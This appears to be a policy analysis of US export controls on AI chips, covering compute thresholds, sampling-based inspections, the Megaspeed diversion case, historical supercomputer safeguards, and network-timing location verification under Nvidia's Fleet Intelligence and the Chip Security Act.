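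The leaderboard also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company can run at once, which depends mostly on the amount of computing power. Suppose two groups have the same model, which is good at finding flaws in software, but one has 758 H100s and the other has 100,000. The second group can run about 130 times as many copies and search about 130 times as many programs in a day. Better software would let both run more copies, but the ratio would stay the same. The same reasoning applies to mass surveillance and automated research, but not to dangers where one good answer is enough, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

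### Which way to adjust a threshold

Officials could update the numbers regularly, and they have already tried several ways to do it. The AI Diffusion Rule raised its company allocations every quarter until the end of 2026. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also describes the rule's threshold for controlled models as "adjustable". The January 2026 limit on sales to China rises automatically with American sales.

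The two fears call for opposite adjustments to the threshold. To keep a particular ability out of reach, BIS would have to lower the threshold as software improves. If the computing power needed for training falls to a third each year, 12 million TPP would have to become 1.3 million after two years, or 84 H100s. After four years it would be nine H100s, little more than a single server. But BIS would have to raise the threshold to keep foreign customers at the same share of the world's computing power. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, 12 million would become 81 million after two years, or about 5,100 H100s.

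Only the second adjustment is practical for long. BIS could not review every customer who rents one server, and models with the feared ability would soon run on equipment it does not control. Numerical limits are therefore better suited to preserving a lead, or restricting how widely someone can run a model, than to keeping a particular ability from spreading.

An outdated threshold also does less damage than an outdated cap because officials can still approve purchases above it. The reported allowances of 100,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent are about 130 times the remote access threshold.

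### Evidence that would settle the matter

Most of the estimates above concern general tests of mathematics, science or conversation, but officials need the same measurements for dangerous abilities. Each year, researchers could find the smallest training run that produces a model with a given level of skill at a task such as breaking into computer networks, and the smallest cluster that can run that model usefully. If the computing power required fell threefold a year, BIS could keep up by reviewing its thresholds annually, but a 16-fold fall would put a threshold out of date within months.

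BIS also needs to know how Chinese customers divide their rented computing power between training, experiments and serving users. It has a good opportunity to ask because, according to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already rent large amounts to these customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain licences if they want to continue. The public can also comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the firm names the threshold as one of the main issues for companies to raise.

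The H200 sales may provide the most direct test of whether the quantity of computing power still matters. ByteDance and Tencent now have some of the chips, while many other Chinese developers have none. If the two companies' models pull ahead of their Chinese rivals' in 2027, or if the companies can suddenly serve many more users, that would be good evidence that it does, though officials would have to allow for differences in staff, data and access to chips abroad. If the companies without H200s keep pace, a numerical limit will be much harder to defend as a way of preserving the American lead.

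## Can inspections show that chips stayed where they were sold?

Most of the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent may buy have to stay outside mainland China. Sales records end at delivery, so they cannot show whether the chips stay there. Officials can find out by visiting the buyer and inspecting the chips, which is called an end-use check. When the visit comes after delivery, BIS calls it a post-shipment verification.

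### What an inspector needs

Suppose a Malaysian company has bought 10,000 H100s and BIS wants to know whether it still has them. The inspectors need a list of the chips by serial number. With only an invoice, they could count 10,000 H100s without knowing whether they were the ones sold. The list should come from the suppliers, because a company that had sold some chips could leave them off its own. Compiling it takes some work because Nvidia often sells chips to a company that builds servers, which may sell the servers to a distributor before they reach the data centre, and each company holds only part of the record.

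American officials have no legal power to enter a building in Malaysia, so inspections there also depend on the buyer's consent, a promise it made to get a licence, or help from the Malaysian government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish a refusal by restricting later sales, and it keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies that it has been unable to check. These measures work well only against companies that want to buy more chips. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls.

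Once inside, inspectors have to match the chips to the list. An H100 sits under a heat sink inside a server, so seeing it means opening the machine, and operators don't want this done while a customer is using it. A label on the outside identifies the server but not necessarily the chips in it. Software can read a running chip's serial number, but inspectors then have to trust a computer that the operator controls.

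Even a perfect count shows only which chips were present on the day of the inspection. If inspectors come once a year and some chips leave at a random time, those chips will have been gone for six months on average by the next visit. More frequent visits shorten that time, and unannounced ones give a dishonest operator less time to prepare.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random from the suppliers' list and ask to see those chips. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, each pick has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that *n* picks all land on chips that are still there is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The inspectors want this chance to be 5 per cent or less, so that they have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. For a missing share *p*, the number of checks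 they need is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With *p* at 1 per cent, this gives 298.1, so they need 299 checks. With *p* at 5 per cent, they need only 59.

| Share of chips missing | Number missing from 100,000 | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10,000 | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | 2,995 |

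The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. About 300 checks give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 1 per cent of the chips are missing, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If each check took ten minutes, 300 would take 50 hours, or about three working days for two inspectors. But 1 per cent of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which is more than the 758 that now trigger the licence requirement for remote access. To have the same chance of noticing the loss of 758 chips from 100,000, inspectors would need about 394 checks.

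Smaller inspections are still useful. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, checking 60 at random has a 45 per cent chance of revealing that at least one is missing. A cloud company that hopes to keep buying chips would be foolish to take that risk.

The arithmetic depends on several assumptions. The list of serial numbers must be complete, and the inspectors, not the operator, must choose from it. The inspectors must have access to every chip they choose. If the operator keeps 5 per cent of the stock in a room they can't enter, no number of checks elsewhere will reveal what is in it. They must also notice whenever a chip they check for is missing. If they notice only half the time, they need about 600 checks instead of 299 to detect a 1 per cent loss. Finally, no chips may move between the selection of serial numbers and the inspection.

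A missing chip may have broken and been sent back for repair or replacement, so a gap doesn't prove diversion. The inspectors would have to ask for the paperwork and then check more chips, because with one gap in 299 checks, the total missing could be a handful or as high as 1.6 per cent, which is 1,600 chips out of 100,000. Gaps are much easier to resolve when operators report every failure and replacement, as BIS's 2025 guidelines for certified facilities required.

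Checking a whole country is harder than checking one site, because a dishonest company may sell all its chips while its neighbours sell none. Malaysia had 55 operating data centres in November 2026, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). If all 55 had started with the same number of advanced chips and three had sold all of theirs, about 5.5 per cent of the country's chips would be missing. A random sample of 54 serial numbers from a national list would have a 95 per cent chance of including a missing chip, but inspectors would have to visit about 35 sites to check them all. If they saved on travel by visiting only six sites, their chance of choosing at least one of the dishonest companies would be about 30 per cent, however many chips they counted at each site.

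When officials have information about which companies are suspicious, they should use it to choose sites rather than pick them at random. A company with an empty office, a recent change of owner or orders far beyond its customers' needs deserves a visit before a well-known cloud provider does. Random visits are still worth making because they can catch companies that look respectable and help officials judge how accurate their suspicions are.

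### Are two-ton racks easy to verify?

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, thought that officials and commentators exaggerated the problem of chip smuggling. At an Amazon Web Services event in Washington in June 2025, he complained that people talked about AI chips as if a smuggler could carry them in a briefcase. He said the chips came in server racks that are "eight feet tall and weigh two tons" (Alper 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). He concluded, "It's very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be" (PC Gamer).

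Sacks is right about counting the newest equipment. Nvidia's GB300 comes in racks of 72 chips, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks. Two people could count every rack in a day. If the owner had sold 1 per cent of the racks, 14 would be missing, which would be hard to hide from anyone who knew how many there should be.

Inspections get harder when chips can be removed without taking the whole rack. A GB300 rack holds 18 removable trays with four chips each, so inspectors would have to look inside to be sure that it was full. Many H100s are in servers of eight, which a few people can lift out and put in a van. The PCIe version of the H100 would fit in a briefcase.

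A rack's size also does little to keep it in place, since it can be removed by lorry, just as it was delivered. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The departments did not say how many of these cases began with an inspection.

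At least one of the largest racks seems to have reached China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Chinese data centre had installed restricted Nvidia chips, and traced one GB300 rack there to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server maker (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). This does not show who diverted the rack, since several companies may have owned it between Gigabyte and the data centre. But the report weakens the idea that racks are too big to smuggle.

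Sacks's argument therefore holds for a willing operator that has a reliable list and lets inspectors in. In the best-documented American investigation of a large chip buyer, officials have had trouble with both the list and physical access.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company with subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and elsewhere. It became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). The New York Times reported that an affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, a figure repeated in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). At roughly $40,000 for each H100 and its share of the server, that would buy about 120,000 chips. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Cotton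 (2025), Tom Cotton cited press reports that Megaspeed's purchases made up nearly 2 per cent of its American supplier's worldwide data centre sales in one year.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. It has not said what the activity was. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The investigation had therefore been open for at least four months, and possibly well over a year, before officials asked for the records they would need to count Megaspeed's chips.

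Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025. Its police and customs officers suspected that several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when they bought servers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police could act only on a breach of Singapore law. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) gives the fullest official account of what followed.

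On 24 June 2025, BIS agents carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed in the presence of Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The American departments described this as an "enforcement action" conducted with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's ministry called the check "voluntary" and said it was the first Singapore had heard of American interest in the company. Singapore's police interviewed Huang on the same day and impounded her passport. The two accounts are compatible, but the word "voluntary" matters because a company that consents to an inspection can also limit it.

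Most of the doubt about the check concerns where the servers were. AsiaOne reports that the check took place in Singapore, but the servers the police were investigating had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them on to another country. Agents in a Singapore office can read documents and question a chief executive, but they can't see a server in Malaysia. Cotton's letter does cite a press report that US officials found controlled chips, still in their boxes, at a Malaysian data centre.

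Nvidia sent its own staff to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that they had found no evidence of diversion and that some of the equipment was still in boxes, waiting to be installed. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that he also testified that an Nvidia lawyer stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the visitors inspect some of the boxes.

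Servers may still be in boxes for an innocent reason, since new data centres often wait months for power or cooling. But boxed servers are also the easiest to ship elsewhere, and a chip that isn't running has to be unpacked before anyone can read its serial number. If the visitors didn't see inside some of the boxes, their finding covered only the other equipment. Stopping sales was the right response to a refusal, and it suggests that Nvidia didn't regard its own visits as conclusive.

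The Malaysian trade ministry also visited data centres used by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main subsidiary in the country. According to Tan, the ministry described the visits as routine monitoring. At least three organisations have therefore visited Megaspeed or its subsidiaries: BIS, Nvidia and the Malaysian ministry. The official American and Singaporean accounts don't state how many chips Megaspeed received, how many of them inspectors saw or how many they could not find. Investigators may have good reasons to withhold these numbers while a criminal case is open, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the June 2025 check was thorough.

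### From the check to the blacklist

After the June check, the Justice Department took over the lead in what became a criminal investigation. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's cut-off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Server makers and distributors hold their own stock, so the chip designer's refusal alone may not be enough to cut off a buyer.

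The Singapore police lacked the records that an inspector needs first. They could not rely on what the companies had declared in Singapore, and needed to compare it with records from the countries the servers came from and went to. They also wanted information about Supermicro, an American server supplier, which the ministry says cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September. Although both governments were investigating the same company, Singapore had received little help by November 2026.

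In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the suspected false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from coming back to Singapore. The finding covered only her responsibility for declarations made in Singapore, so it does not settle whether any servers later left Malaysia. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

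Singapore has had more success in other server cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) lists three people charged in February 2025 with fraud by false representation over server purchases, a fourth charged in April 2026, and four companies also facing charges. The fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. A host government can evidently punish lies about where servers are going even if it doesn't enforce American export rules.

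On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, its parent company Swiftdata, four Megaspeed subsidiaries and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by the export regulations, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would do so in future. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. Bot Mutiny also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

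Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and described its business as "legitimate and lawful" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to the company had been found at data centres in Shanghai. The Chinese data centre in Bonifacic's article has links to Alice Huang. Nvidia's chief executive testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. These accounts are press reports and one supplier's opinion, and no court or government has found that Megaspeed broke the rules.

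BIS was right not to wait for proof. Unlike a prosecutor, an export official doesn't have to prove what a company did, only decide whether to trust it with more chips, and a buyer's refusal to open its boxes is a good reason not to. The weakness was the seventeen-month delay between the check and the listing. An inspection that raises serious doubts is of little use if the buyer can keep importing for that long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

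BIS's listing places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, apparently by mistake. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that the company was neither Malaysian nor a data centre operator or tenant there, and Tan identifies it as the Indonesian subsidiary. The error probably makes little practical difference, but the listing came out of a two-year investigation, and a worldwide inspection system would require BIS to keep track of thousands of companies that are watched less closely.

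### Alibaba and the limits of a location check

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A person told Reuters that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, and that such payments were common in the industry.

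Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The denial of diversion could be true even if the reports about Johor are accurate, because for years BIS had not counted renting out computing power as an export. Inspectors in Johor could have found every chip in place without learning anything about Alibaba.

*Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that, in an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations. Although a pledge is not a sale, Apex might have gained control of the equipment without anyone moving a server if Speedmatrix had defaulted. As a Chinese-owned company, Apex would have needed a licence for any advanced chips. Inspectors should therefore ask to see loan and security agreements as well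 as the machines, since a serial number identifies a chip but not who has a claim on it.

### Supercomputer safeguards in the 1980s and 1990s

The United States has tried much closer supervision before, with supercomputers. In the 1980s and 1990s, it often made foreign buyers accept a safeguard plan before an American company could deliver the machine. India, for example, received a Cray X-MP for monsoon forecasting on these terms in the late 1980s. By the mid-1990s, the export regulations listed conditions that officials could impose. A buyer might have to post security staff at the site, supervise the machine around the clock and keep logs of its use. The security staff could inspect programs and stop a run that did not fit the approved purpose. The exporter might also have to station its own people there to guide the security staff.

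These plans covered both where the machine was and how it was used, which a yearly visit can't do. They were practical because there were few such machines and each cost millions of dollars. As ordinary computers caught up and the government raised its licence limits, many more exports went out without a plan.

In late 1997, after American computers had turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to check in person every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to the countries covered by the 1996 limits. This removed the sampling problem, since officials had to see every machine, but the number of required visits grew as computers improved and more of them exceeded the threshold.

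GAO concluded in 1998 that visits helped to detect and deter the physical diversion of computers but, as officials usually carried them out, did not establish how the computers were being used. Some governments, including China's, had not allowed visits. In 2004, GAO reviewed post-shipment checks on a wider range of sensitive goods and found that officials often failed to check whether buyers were keeping to the conditions of their licences. Many officials lacked the technical training to do so, and China still restricted access.

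AI data centres are in some ways better suited to the older safeguard plans than the computers of the late 1990s were. Chips are useful for training large models mainly when thousands of them are together, so a few resident inspectors could watch over equipment worth billions of dollars. They could see every delivery and departure, open boxes as they arrived and report a missing rack the same day. The cost would be small compared with the price of 100,000 chips, and officials could require resident inspection for the very largest purchases. Resident inspection would make no sense for a company with a single eight-chip server. Such buyers would still depend on occasional visits or on some way for chips to report their location.

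## Can a chip prove its own location?

Few data centres are big enough to justify resident inspectors. At the others, officials could use location verification, in which the chip provides evidence of its location. This would suit the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent must keep outside mainland China, because officials could check every running chip daily instead of sampling a few once a year.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* includes satellite positioning among the main options, but satellite signals are weak indoors and AI chips have no receivers for them. False signals can also mislead a receiver, a problem that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved. Most proposals therefore measure how long a message takes to travel over a network.

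### How a delay becomes a distance

The method depends on a secret number, called a private key, that the manufacturer stores in each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed them. Advanced AI chips already have such keys.

Suppose BIS wants to know whether an H100 sold to a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, is still there. A trusted server at a known address in Singapore, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

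Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in empty space. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is half the delay multiplied by that speed:

d = ½ × 200 × t

Here *d* is in kilometres and *t* in milliseconds. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. A circle of that radius includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur but ends far from China. A chip in Guangdong, in southern China, would be roughly 2,600 km away and would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

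| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor data centres | 40 km | 0.4 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Hainan, the nearest Chinese province | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Guangdong | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

Signals can travel faster than they do in fibre, so a cautious official would use the last column, which assumes the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km per millisecond. No signal can exceed that speed. The 5-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 750 km, still far from China.

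*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine distance estimates from several landmarks to narrow the area where a chip could be. If a server in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in 1.5 milliseconds, the fibre formula would put the chip within 150 km of the server. Officials would then know that someone had moved it from Johor Bahru, about 300 km away, even if it was still in Malaysia.

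### Why only a fast reply is conclusive

Distance sets a minimum time for a reply, and many things can add to it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls the round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A reply after 30 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes both Johor and Guangdong. This measurement can't rule out that the chip has left Malaysia, but it doesn't show that it has.

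Even when a chip is where its owner says it is, its reply often takes longer than the formula suggests. Cables follow coasts and roads, and traffic between two nearby towns may pass through an exchange in a distant city. Busy equipment holds messages in a queue, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. If the cable route from a landmark in Singapore to a data centre in Johor were 700 km long, the reply would take at least 7 milliseconds and could show only that the chip was within 700 km of the landmark. This hardly matters for Malaysia, since a circle of that radius would still exclude China.

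Network delay matters much more near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China. A short detour in the signal's route would use up that time. Landmarks inside or next to the data centres would help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the measurement can be very precise when the landmark is very close.

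Repeating the test also helps, because network congestion varies while the distance stays the same. The fastest of many replies therefore gives the tightest limit on how far away the chip can be. Officials can then treat a chip as accounted for only if it has recently replied fast enough. A slow reply doesn't prove wrongdoing, but the owner would need to explain it.

Some researchers prefer to estimate the most likely location from past measurements of the same network. This can give a smaller area than the simple formula, but it assumes that traffic still behaves as it did when they collected the data. A larger area that relies only on physics is better evidence for deciding whether to punish someone.

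### Proposals and tests since 2024

In 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* said that advanced chips were straightforward to smuggle and that nobody could know where a chip was, or who owned it, after export. Two think tanks had begun working on remedies. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published that January, considered chips that would need a renewable licence to keep working, and chips that would connect only to a fixed group of others. Both would limit a smuggler's use of a chip, but they would not reveal its location. The draft rule of March 2026 had a condition for small orders that resembled the second idea.

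In April 2024, Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) set out the timing method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They wanted regulators to use the results to choose which companies to investigate and to find missing chips. They also thought regulators might one day remotely lock chips found in forbidden places. Collecting location evidence does not require remote locking, but the two ideas have been hard to separate politically.

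The estimated time until the method could work has shortened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated it highly feasible but two to four years away, with relatively low precision. By September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* listed it among the methods that could be in use in about a year. Engineers had already made a rudimentary version work on H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used Google Cloud servers as landmarks, so a government might not need to build its own network.

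The H100 test used a chip that Nvidia had been selling for years, so it shows that existing chips can take part. It doesn't show how the system would perform if the owner wanted it to fail. Avellar and Grunewald judged the method as effective as a site visit, giving both their highest rating, but nobody has yet tested it on a large scale against real smugglers.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developing the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy about 310 H100s at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server.

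Other researchers have worked on identifying the chip, because the method fails if the landmark is timing the wrong one. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identified GPUs by small physical differences instead of a stored key, and re-identified up to 100 per cent of them in small tests. A worldwide scheme would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, and even 99.9 per cent accuracy would leave 100 mistakes in every 100,000. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* combines a similar fingerprint with the distance limit, for rented chips whose built-in keys the customer can't use. The paper states that this method relies on a cooperative host, since a host can always refuse to run the test or switch off the power.

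### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the company made it generally available for free in May 2026. Data centres use it mainly to monitor the health and performance of their GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, it combines reports from the servers with communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites.

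Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning the newer foreign companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relays a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Megaspeed became an official partner in 2023, so the condition would cover companies like it.

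Coverage is still small. Nvidia puts it at over 100,000 data centre GPUs, and Megaspeed's affiliate alone spent enough to buy about 120,000. The new requirement also excludes foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

Nvidia's power to enforce the requirement is limited too. It can refuse to sell more chips to a company that removes the software, but Megaspeed kept importing its chips after Nvidia cut it off. Server makers and distributors would have to impose the same condition. Nvidia also describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. If BIS sees the results only when it audits someone, the tool will make inspections easier but won't help officials decide when one is needed.

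### The Chip Security Act

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore location verification for advanced chips. The plan set no deadline and did not propose making the feature mandatory.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 would have required chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before they could be exported.

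The wording had changed by June 2026, when Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, asked for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism can be a timed reply from the chip, periodic site audits or, under certain conditions, a statement from an American company that it still controls all the chips. The Commerce Department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so it could comply with that version without any chip sending a timed reply to a landmark.

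This flexibility is sensible up to a point. An American cloud company that owns and runs its own data centre in Japan poses less risk than a new company in Malaysia with unknown investors. But a department under pressure to approve sales could choose the least demanding mechanism for everyone. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described amateur, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so a company might know when to expect them. The post discusses an earlier version with the same wording.

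Huizenga's amendment gave the department 210 days to report to Congress on the available mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. If a law with those deadlines passed in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. The department would then study stronger mechanisms. It could require them up to two years after finishing the study, possibly in late 2030.

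A less noticed provision of the amendment may be more useful than the location check. It would allow the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Inspectors would then have the list of serial numbers they need, compiled from sources other than the buyer.

The bill's prospects improved quickly in the second half of 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it unanimously in March. By July, senators planned to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval in early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales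 to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval needed.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The deadlines and options in the negotiated text may differ from those in the June amendment.

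### Objections from Nvidia and the chip industry

Nvidia's main public objection was about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in way to control or disable chips remotely would give hackers an opening and damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software that the owner controlled. Fleet Intelligence was software of this kind until Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers.

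Reber's argument is strong against a kill switch, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down thousands of chips at once. It is weaker against a signed reply to a random number, which gives the landmark no control over the chip. The software that sends the reply could still contain flaws, so it should be small and open to outside review.

Huizenga's amendment partly met this objection. Under it, the section did not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that limits where a chip can work, physical changes to hardware, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. The amendment would not ban such requirements, because the department would keep its other powers under export law. A foreign buyer worried about American control would have good reason to want a clear prohibition.

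In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, raised a different objection, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but they never put it in writing.

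Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's later actions support it. Nvidia has since required its customers to run location checks, so it can hardly call them infeasible. The word "untested" is still fair, because Fleet Intelligence has so far worked mostly for customers who chose to install it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) also reports that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling.

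Location checks need not reveal much about a chip's owner. A landmark can confirm that a chip is within 500 km of Singapore without revealing which building it is in or what it is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more private arrangement, in which a specially protected chip would measure its own delay and report only that it was in an allowed area. This would require more trust in the chip, so officials would have to weigh the owner's privacy against the strength of the evidence.

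The sponsors also answer the complaint that tracking would hurt American sales. *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, promised "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict sales widely or accept a lot of smuggling. Buyers have good reason to accept tracking if BIS relaxes its rules in return. But the June amendment only required the department to send Congress any recommendations it had for more flexibility.

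Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote Carnegie's proposals for revising the caps, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this desire "may not exist for much longer". Congress evidently still wants to restrict access, and enforcing even the administration's more permissive H200 policy requires some way to tell whether chips have stayed outside the mainland.

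### What the chip cannot tell officials

A signature shows only that someone used the chip's key. If the key leaves the chip, the landmark may be measuring the distance to something else. Tee and Happel note that someone with physical access might be able to extract a key, and the owner of a data centre has unlimited physical access. The firmware that answers the landmark must also be genuine and up to date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* judged that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware was probably not secure enough, so a reliable system might need new chips.

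Officials therefore have to choose between wide coverage soon and stronger evidence later. Software for existing chips would probably expose careless smugglers and raise costs for capable ones. Officials would be unwise to rely on software alone for the largest buyers until chips have better protected keys.

Chips already abroad are another problem. The June amendment applied to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a country after the requirement begins, so a data centre that already had 10,000 H100s and kept them would fall outside it. Its owner could install the software voluntarily, and BIS could make that a condition of further sales, but an owner with no plans to buy more would have little reason to agree. Chips already smuggled into China are even less likely to get the software.

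The method also needs a running chip with a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it gives no useful evidence during shipping and storage, when diversion is often easiest. It could not have located Megaspeed's boxed servers. Some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the public internet for security, and would need a landmark on site.

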